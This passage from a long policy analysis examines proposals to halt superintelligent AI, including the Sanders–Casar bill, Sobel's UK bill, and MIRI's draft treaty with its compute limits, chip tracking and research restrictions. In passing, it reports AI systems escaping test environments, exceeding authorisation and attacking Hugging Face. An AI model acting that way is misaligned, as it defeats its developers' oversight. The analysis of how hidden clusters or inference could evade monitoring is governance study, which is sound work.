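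Opposition to data centres is weak evidence of support for a halt. About 45 measures on data centres were on local ballots in November 2026, and voters passed about 33 restrictive ones, but Landes notes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. A developer could meet all those objections by building its own power station somewhere else. People with such different reasons can agree to start a moratorium and then disagree about when to end it.

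### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had the staff and rules to regulate it and enforce safety practices.

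The sponsors' reasons are mixed in the same way. Sanders told reporters that if the heads of AI companies admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make more advanced products (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The sponsors' press release describes AI as a technology that "nobody can fully predict or control" (reprinted in Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). Both statements are close to the knowledge-gap premise. Yet Sanders' office also complained that companies were racing ahead "without proper safety precautions" (quoted in MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*), which suggests that proper precautions exist and the companies are failing to take them.

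As evidence, the office cites incidents in which systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments or went beyond what their developers had authorised. One is the Hugging Face attack, which, as argued above, fits either gap. Meta's model reached the internet because of a faulty test set-up and then hacked another company. Casar worries about superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans" as well as about rogue AI, so he would still have a reason for the ban if somebody solved alignment.

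Employees of AI companies who endorsed the bill gave reasons of different strengths (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong", and that nobody should gamble on it. His view requires only the uncertainty claim, that nobody knows of a technique that would work. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the present path. That is close to the inadequacy claim, that existing techniques would fail.

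The definition of superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* changed during September. The summary that Sanders and Casar released with the announcement included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. In the release of 23 September, the system must exceed human performance across most domains. The earlier wording would have permanently banned AGI, which only has to equal people. The later wording still covers systems that are only slightly better than people in most fields, which is well short of what MIRI means by superintelligence, a system much better than people in nearly all fields.

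Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. Such a system would be illegal even if its makers had proved that it would never do this. The permanent ban would therefore stay in force even if researchers found a technical solution, and Landes points out that Congress would have to pass another law to lift it.

The temporary pause would cover AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and the head of the new department would revise that threshold every year. The Standard explains that until the department is ready, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. Read literally, this would prevent a developer from retraining a released model to correct a safety fault.

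The threshold is ten times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and its effect would depend on the yearly revisions, in which a secretary who preferred growth could raise it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, the department would have to lower the threshold to about 3.7 × 10²³ within three years just to keep the same capability out of reach.

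The bill would let the pause end once a department is working and has rules, even if no one has learned how to make superintelligence safe. Developers would then submit plans before development and obtain approval before deployment. If no safety technique is known to suffice, officials would have to either approve systems they couldn't show to be safe or refuse every application, which would turn the pause into a halt. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which assumes that developers can remove them and that inspectors can tell a removed capability from a hidden one.

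Another restriction in the bill could stop development even after the pause. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Casar emphasised on a press call that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

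This may be the strictest part of the bill, because some existing models may already have the first two abilities. How much the law would halt depends on who interprets the wording. Officials who took the ability to deceive humans literally could ban chatbots that millions of people use. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes for medical breakthroughs, so he presumably wants a narrower reading.

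Other bills in the same Congress would impose duties on AI developers without stopping development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes one, the Frontier Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require audits by independent assessors licensed by a new under secretary of commerce. It would also allow a conditional pause, in which the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the means to shut their systems down, a small version of MIRI's off switch.

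The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act was still in committee in both chambers after the November elections. Landes reports that Democrats won control of both chambers, and Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, wants the party to take up the pause and the ban on its first day. But unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress starts in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Trump could veto any bill that passed, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

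### Alex Sobel's bill in Britain

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, argued more directly from the lack of a known safety technique when he introduced the British bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, on 8 September 2026. He told the House of Commons that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. He also appealed to sovereignty, describing a superintelligence as a rogue power stationed inside Britain's data centres.

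Sobel started from a more ordinary position in December 2025, when he reminded his party that its manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). He wanted regulation that would steer companies away from uncontrollable superintelligence. The bill is far stricter than the manifesto, whose promise a government could keep with compulsory tests and incident reports.

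The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI drafted, defines a superintelligence by its power over the state. An AI system qualifies if it can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. It doesn't have to be better than people at mathematics or anything else, so a specialised hacking system might qualify. A brilliant system might not qualify if it had no means of defeating the authorities. As in the American bill, a system that met the definition would be illegal even if it were perfectly obedient.

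The draft would make it a crime to develop a superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, or to facilitate its development. It lists four "precursor skills" that the government must watch: cyberattack, human manipulation, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as weapons. Each counts only if the AI can use it without meaningful human direction. Work designed to materially improve one of these skills would count as facilitating superintelligence. If a developer's work materially improved one by accident, a court would presume there had been a substantial risk, then consider whether the developer had acted unreasonably.

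The draft would write into law the premise that no known safety technique suffices, since a company could apply every known practice for controlling a superintelligence and still be guilty of building one. A developer accused of intentionally developing a superintelligence could not argue in its defense that it had followed a voluntary code or its own safety commitment, or that it meant to do good. In a recklessness case, a court would consider extra precautions only if they were meant to prevent a superintelligence from being created, not to manage one afterwards.

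The safety practices that the bill enforces are meant to keep systems weak. The home secretary would have to write rules on how developers filter training data to reduce material that would improve the precursor skills, and on how they avoid rewarding those skills in training. The home secretary would also have to give Parliament evidence that the precautions work, and review that evidence at least every six months. This is a much easier scientific problem than alignment, since removing hacking manuals from the data is easier than ensuring that a model brilliant at hacking is benevolent. It may still be difficult, because a model that learns to write good software learns much of what it needs to attack software. The draft requires the home secretary to cover such transferable abilities too, which could bring ordinary coding assistants under the rules.

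The bill also contains a conditional pause. If a precursor skill is approaching a dangerous level, the home secretary can order a developer to stop for up to six months and can renew the order, even if the developer has broken no rule. The bill would bind the Crown, so the government's own researchers would not be exempt. This would close, in Britain, one of the loopholes Bostrom warns about, in which a pause drives development into the military.

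The draft also bans automated AI research, with the same maximum penalties as for building a superintelligence. The ban covers AI systems that substantially carry out research on AI and choose their methods without a person's approval at each important stage. It has no exception for safety research, so it could cover the experiment by Chen and colleagues in which AI agents invented and tested ways to make models more honest. A British team that repeated the experiment might risk prison. The ban makes sense to anyone who fears a runaway improvement in AI more than they value the agents' help, but it would block one of the more promising ways to reduce the knowledge gap.

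The comparison below covers the penalties and scope of the two bills. The American details come from The Standard, MeriTalk and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and the British ones from ControlAI's draft.

| | US bill | UK bill |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Temporary pause from 10²⁵ operations, revised yearly | No numerical limit; designated suppliers record who uses their computing power and for what |
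| Individuals | Up to 20 years in prison for some reckless breaches; a 10-year ban from the industry for others | Up to life in prison |
| Companies | Forced dissolution, loss of authorisation to operate, forfeiture of assets | A fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater; forfeiture of models and equipment |
| Duty abroad | Seek international agreements and use export controls | Seek a worldwide prohibition and hold ministerial meetings twice a year |

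The British bill has no end date and no procedure for lifting the ban, so Parliament would have to repeal the law to end the ban. It also covers only activities in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind is based in London, but most of the leading developers are American, so a ban in Britain alone would do little to delay superintelligence. The bill's main effect would have to come from the negotiations.

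Sobel's bill is very unlikely to become law. It is a private member's bill, and such bills rarely pass without the government's support. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government will not support it, though ministers are exploring narrower measures against risks to national security.

### What the campaigns have achieved

No campaign has achieved the halt it asked for. The leading laboratories did not adopt the six-month pause requested in 2023, and no government then imposed a moratorium. PauseAI cites US polls in which 64% to 69% of the public supported a pause, but that support doesn't show how many people would accept higher prices or slower medical progress to get one.

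The campaigns have had more success in changing what politicians discuss. California Insider reported that over 100 British lawmakers, including a former minister for AI, supported ControlAI's campaign by December 2025. Sobel writes that the total has since passed 125. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Luciana Berger, a former MP who now sits in the House of Lords, was leading the effort. These politicians have endorsed binding regulation of the most powerful AI, but ControlAI can't count all of them as supporters of a ban. Far fewer had backed an earlier proposal, also from Sobel, to let a minister shut down data centres in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* lists more than ten MPs who supported it.

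In the United States, a release from Sanders' office still cited the FLI letter three years after it appeared. It also quoted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would also stop, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who favoured trying to slow down on similar terms. These statements make it harder for companies to argue that a pause is absurd, but leave them free to continue until everyone else agrees. It is also difficult to say how much of the change is due to campaigners, because much of Sanders' and Sobel's evidence came from the incidents of summer 2026, which no campaign caused.

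Trump, the most powerful opponent, called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" in September 2026, and told the United Nations that his government would only encourage superintelligence. He also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams infers that he didn't know "superintelligence" already had a specific meaning. If the new usage catches on, campaigners will have to explain that they want to ban only one kind of "super intelligence".

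Some people who share the campaigners' fears think the bills go too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse their ban and asked for "a more measured approach". In the statement Roll Call quotes, he did not say which parts he would change. PauseAI concedes that a badly implemented pause can backfire.

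The most common practical objection is that a country that stops alone will be overtaken. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that China is six months behind, which gives this objection some support. Steinhauser wants an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. Both bills would require their governments to seek international agreements, but neither would delay the domestic ban until one existed.

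## How a halt would be enforced

Governments would need inspectors to enforce a halt, as they would to enforce safety rules, but the inspectors would have an easier question to answer. They would only have to check that nobody had trained a model, rather than judge whether it was safe or at least whether the developer had tested it well enough. This is a great advantage if nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, because the inspectors wouldn't need to know either.

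Whoever writes the rules has to decide how large a training run to forbid, which depends on where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained model can do, but no one can confidently predict that before training, so their draft agreement uses compute thresholds instead. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence, so inspectors wouldn't have to prove what a developer intended.

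### The limits on training

The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The council would act by consensus, so each could veto any decision. A technical body would do the daily work. Its director-general could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers would need no permission below 10²². For runs between the two, a developer would submit its code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. If the model then showed worrying capabilities, the technical body could order a pause. Inspectors would need some ability to recognise danger in these runs, as a licensing authority does.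 The director-general could also allow larger runs for purposes deemed safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, and granting these exemptions would require the same ability.

By the middle of 2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit. One was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Developers had released the weights of many of these models, so no government could stop people from running them. The draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models.

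### Counting and watching chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are much easier to count than computer programs. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips at a declared site. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. The chips would still belong to their owners, who could use them remotely.

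The figure of 16 is based on how long training would take. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with a small undeclared cluster could therefore do a little unmonitored training, but a prohibited run would be very slow. The separate limit on existing models is weaker, because the owner of a legal 16-chip cluster could break that limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days.

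A cheat could also use more chips and hide them. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The table shows how many H100s would be needed to finish a run in 90 days, given the chips' speed, and how hard a cluster of that size would be to find, given these judgements.

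| Size of the secret run | H100s needed | Chance of finding the site |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 130 | Perhaps poor |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,300 | Unclear |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 13,000 | Probably good |

Satellites and power records alone might therefore miss a training run at the legal limit, though they would probably reveal one a hundred times larger. This is a reason to set the limit well below the level thought to be dangerous, as Scher and colleagues say they have done.

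New chips should be easier to track than old ones, because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. Only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. However, China is building its own supply chain, which would give inspectors more factories to watch. Taiwan's status would also complicate an agreement led by China, but there is a precedent for inspections there: Taiwan lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States, even though it is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

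Once the chips were at a declared site, inspectors would have to distinguish training from inference (running an existing model). With 2025 algorithms, training requires much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could insist on slow cables. They could also install cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

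Chips might eventually report their own use. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Aarne, Fist and Withers that chip security able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might take only months. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress, so their plan begins with people at the sites.

Researchers outside MIRI have also worked on verification. In a 2025 paper, Mauricio Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of it. If each of six independent checks had a 40% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it is about 95%. That chance would be lower if one trick, such as a false register of chips, could defeat several checks. An Oxford report from the same year also covers verification for AI agreements, but it is not fully independent support for MIRI's plan because Scher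 is one of its 27 authors.

### Why research would have to stop too

A limit on computation works only while dangerous models need a lot of it, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time until a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today takes only 10²² is

*t* = ln(100) / ln(*r*).

For *r* = 3, the estimate given earlier, *t* is 4.2 years. Scher and colleagues take that rate from a study of language models that Ho and colleagues published in March 2024. The rate is an average of past progress, and progress may have sped up since. For *r* = 6, *t* is 2.6 years.

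The next table shows how long 16 undeclared H100s would need to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today.

| Years from now | If the computation needed falls threefold a year | If it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 731 days | 731 days |
| 1 | 244 days | 122 days |
| 2 | 81 days | 20 days |
| 3 | 27 days | 3.4 days |

The technical body could respond by lowering the limits. But to keep the same protection at the threefold rate, it would have to cut the 16-chip limit to a single chip after two and a half years, and after that the limits would begin to cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to do so.

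They therefore want to restrict research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The restrictions would also cover better AI chips and methods of training a model across many sites. If those training methods weren't restricted, somebody might link a hundred legal clusters of 16 chips and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, provided the links didn't slow the training. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue.

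The restrictions could help a great deal even if they were imperfect. If they slowed efficiency gains from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the hundredfold fall would take about 11 years instead of four. But Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades. For the fall to take 20 years, efficiency could improve by no more than about 26% a year.

Each government would have an agency that warned researchers away from restricted topics and penalised those who ignored the warnings. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Watching that many people is feasible, but about 70,000 attend the leading AI conferences, and millions know the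 basics.

The United States has restricted research in a similar way before. Under a 1946 law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. Nobody knows whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled the question.

The draft agreement is weakest in its restrictions on research, which are the hardest part for inspectors to check. A new algorithm may begin with a few people and ordinary computers, which are much harder to spot than an enormous new chip factory. Scher and colleagues concede that a small group working on a different kind of AI could escape notice. The chip limits are the easiest part to check, but they can last only if the research restrictions hold.

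### Progress without large training runs

AI systems can also improve after training. Users find better prompts, and developers let a model use more computation for each answer, as OpenAI did with its o-series of models. Neither requires a prohibited training run. The technical body would test models and watch for such gains, and could then tighten the limits. But the limits apply to new training, so tightening them would not make an existing model less capable.

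An existing model could also do restricted research. Inspectors would find this hard to detect, because chips look much the same whether the model running on them is designing a better training method or answering customers' questions. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought the problem manageable, because models at the time didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. That judgement now looks dated, since the AI agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment invented and tested ways to make models better behaved, and the same skills could make models more capable. A halt that began now would need much closer supervision of inference than the draft provides.

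### Secret projects and open defection

The draft relies partly on informants to expose secret projects that satellites miss. Governments would offer them asylum, and contracts that forbade them to speak would be void. If 200 people worked on a secret project and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them would report it that year. A government might reduce that chance considerably by threatening their families.

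A country that suspected another of cheating could request a challenge inspection, and inspectors would get access within 24 hours of the council's approval. But approval requires consensus, so China could veto an American request to inspect a suspected secret site, and the United States could veto a Chinese one. Each country would keep its intelligence service and its right to inspect declared sites, and could treat a veto as a sign of guilt, but it couldn't use the draft's procedure to inspect the suspected site.

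If a country broke the agreement openly, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its AI facilities. Any member with credible evidence could act, and the council would review the action afterwards. Members would agree in advance not to regard a measured strike as an act of aggression. This adds conditions to the idea behind Yudkowsky's remark in TIME about airstrikes. The threat is credible against a small state, but carrying it out against the United States or China would risk war between nuclear powers, and a government under attack may treat the strike as aggression despite having agreed not to.

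Members could leave the halt agreement with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable their large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and also acquired nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is generally considered a success because it kept the number of nuclear states low. By MIRI's standard, a similar record for superintelligence would be a catastrophe, because one failure anywhere could kill everyone.

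Scher and colleagues considered slowing defection by having governments destroy the chips and the factories, which a defector might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because it would take away the benefits of existing AI, and because they are optimistic that inspection and determined enforcement would be enough. As a further safeguard, they suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's clusters.

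A two-country agreement would also fail if nobody enforced it elsewhere. Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer would catch up with today's frontier within a couple of years. They therefore propose denying chips to countries that stay out and offering monitored use to those that join.

### Surveillance and the abuse of power

An agency that knows where every large cluster is, what runs on it and where AI researchers work could do a lot of harm if misused. A government could call a rival's project dangerous or question researchers for political reasons. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency as safeguards. They also point out that the US government already inspects nuclear plants and conducts extensive surveillance.

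Their main reply is that the present course is worse. If a company built an aligned superintelligence, one to ten people might control it, and they could gain power that nobody could take back. This reply is a little awkward for MIRI, which doesn't expect anyone to align a superintelligence soon, because a misaligned one would give its makers no lasting power. The reply works better against optimists, who expect alignment to succeed and so have more reason to worry about who would own the result. People who think superintelligence is impossible or very distant can reject the reply, because in their view the surveillance would bring no benefit.

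### Building up to an agreement in stages

The political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, so Scher and colleagues describe stages that could lead up to it, as a possible path rather than a recommendation. The American and Chinese leaders would start with a joint declaration, which might include a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Both governments would also begin to track chips and study verification. Next they would set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential lists of data centres and warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate the training ban and bring it into force only after these steps. The restrictions would stay until people had solved the problems that made them necessary.

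Arms control has often developed gradually. The test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect, and in 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their size. But a gradual approach takes time, and MIRI argues that delay makes a halt harder to enforce.

### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the US side, said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

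The incident channel needs a lot of work before it can be useful. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on. The channel therefore depends on incident reporting, an ordinary safety practice that many countries still lack.

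In a November speech, Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing these practices would help close the adoption gap, but would do little for anyone who thinks no known practice is enough.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and in starting any major military operation (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two governments had planned a formal round of the dialogue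 for November, but it is unclear whether it took place. China's account of the summit included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, though The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

The two governments have begun some of the early steps in MIRI's stages. Their understanding on military AI is an unwritten version of the declaration in the first stage, and their incident channel resembles the secure channels in the second. They have announced no exchange of data-centre lists, no warnings before training runs and no limit on training. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

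Trump's position is unclear. After Shenzhen, he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, and MIRI's agreement is a very strict form of such regulation. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

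Days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Export controls could give American officials practice in tracking chips. They also give China a reason to make its own. Bessent said that China was trying to do this and was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy. The more of the supply chain China builds for itself, the more a future agreement would depend on China letting inspectors in.

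## How the missing knowledge would be gained and when a halt would end

Governments would have to keep monitoring chips and researchers until the condition for ending the halt was met. If the halt was imposed because nobody knew how to make superintelligence safe, the natural condition is that people have learned how. Campaigners have worded this condition in several ways, and some versions would be much easier to check than others.

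### Four exit conditions

In 2024 MIRI asked for a halt until humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, had "drastically changed". It did not say how much change would be enough, so two researchers could agree about every result in the field and still disagree about whether to resume.

Scher and colleagues give more specific conditions for ending a halt, though they leave the details open to debate. They suggest waiting until the alignment field has been solving problems successfully for years, there is an established consensus that its methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse and proliferation are in place. A cautious project would then resume development under global monitoring. World leaders could add other conditions, for example about unemployment or concentrated power.

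PauseAI would allow training above GPT-4's level only if developers could guarantee safety. The signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence want a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. Read strictly, these are minimum requirements, so a government could keep the ban even after both were met. Yoshua Bengio, Richard Branson and others repeated the two conditions in a later declaration, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

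Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures (Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*). That may well be the intention, but the demand has the same effect as a ban as long as nobody has them.

| Proposal | What must be true | Could anyone test it? |
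|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2024 | Knowledge has drastically changed, and careless or malicious people can't get hold of the systems | Knowledge: no measure given. Security: partly |
| Scher and colleagues | A years-long record of solved problems, consensus on methods, controls on misuse, a monitored project | Mostly, though the record comes from weaker systems and the consensus could be wrong |
| PauseAI | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | Safety: no, unless "guaranteed" means only a very low risk |
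| 2025 Statement | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | Yes, by survey, once somebody sets the percentages |

A record of solved problems is the easiest of these to check, but it would tell governments less than they might hope. If researchers attempt *n* similar problems and solve them all, the failure rate could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

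Ten successes in ten attempts are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 successes in a row. The calculation also assumes that the next problem resembles the earlier ones, and MIRI's main worry is that aligning the first superintelligence will be unlike them.

Pollsters could measure a consensus, but somebody would have to decide whom to ask and how many must agree. In October 2026 about 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a register of incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, did not sign and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures (*Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026)). If the three can't agree on what existing systems have done, a consensus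 on a superintelligence nobody has built may be a long way off.

### Recognising the safe point

During a halt, inspectors don't have to judge whether an AI is safe. If somebody proposed to resume, officials would have to answer that question, which nobody could answer when the halt began. A footnote to MIRI's 2024 update warned that regulators might find it difficult to tell when it had become safe to continue. Developers who wanted to resume would present evidence that few people outside the field could assess. Officials who couldn't assess it would have to go with the majority of experts or give in to whoever pressed hardest.

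Nora Belrose, who thinks AI is fairly easy to control, has a similar worry. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), she predicts that the debate over when to lift a pause would become a culture war almost unconnected to the state of safety research. She also expects the paused countries to quarrel about it, perhaps violently.

MIRI's draft agreement has no end date, but a conference would review it every three years. The United States and China, as the first members of its Executive Council, would both have to agree to any amendment. This requirement makes it less likely that the halt would end too soon, but either country could also block a justified end to it, for example because it expected the other to gain more from renewed development.

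*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys proposals for ending such agreements and recommends starting with a fixed period. Governments would set up a new organisation at the beginning, and it would specify the conditions for safe development when the period ended. That way nobody has to write the conditions before knowing what they should be. However, governments would be agreeing to conditions they hadn't seen, and the jobs of the organisation's staff might depend on the restrictions continuing.

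### Whether alignment research would stall

All these conditions assume that researchers would keep learning during a halt, which Belrose doubts. She argues that alignment depends on feedback, with researchers observing how a system behaves, choosing a correction and seeing whether it works. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She found it hard to imagine GPT-4 being substantially more aligned, so she saw little left to learn from it.

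Belrose also thinks alignment and capability are nearly inseparable. Training on human ratings, for example, made language models both better behaved and more useful, so an official who had to approve safety research but forbid capability research would have had trouble classifying it. She expects that requiring such approval would slow safety research substantially, as the US Food and Drug Administration slows medical research.

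Her historical evidence is the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. MIRI, by its own account, failed in its research. She considers Russell's programme on "assistance games", which began in 2016, another failure because it turned out to have little bearing on modern deep learning. She expects a pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false ideas become orthodoxy because no experiment can refute them.

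Events since 2023 support only part of her argument. Researchers confined to GPT-4 would have known less about how agents go wrong, because more capable models have failed in ways that nobody could have studied in GPT-4, as when agents attacked Hugging Face. But the same failures count against her view that alignment was keeping up with capability. Because of them, researchers would also have much more to study during a halt that began now than during one that began in 2023.

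Much of that work could go on under MIRI's draft, which lets people keep using existing models. In the experiment where AI agents reduced ten alignment failures, each attempt trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor. If that processor was an H100 running at half speed, each attempt took about 10¹⁸ operations and all 1,601 took about 1.4 × 10²¹, well below the 10²² at which the draft begins requiring approval. The draft's restrictions on research are a bigger obstacle than its compute limits, because a method that makes models more honest might also make them more capable.

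Both sides can cite MIRI's failures. Belrose can point to years of theory that produced no solution. MIRI can reply that such failures are to be expected if the problem is very hard, in which case the world needs more time. Neither inference is very strong, because MIRI was small and its 2017 programme was largely engineering rather than theory. But its record does raise an awkward question for supporters of a halt about what researchers would do with extra decades that they couldn't do in the last two.

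The AI Futures Project offers a partial answer in its AI 2040 scenario. Its "Plan A" is a treaty between the United States and China to slow the race while alignment and control research continues, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. Data centres that train frontier models would publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques so that outside scientists could work on them too. Progress would continue at roughly its historic pace and reach superintelligence around 2040, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If alignment was still unsolved, the plan would let a pause continue indefinitely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, thinks alignment is probably solvable, but Rodriguez and Cox report that overall he expects that "we are not going to solve these problems in time".

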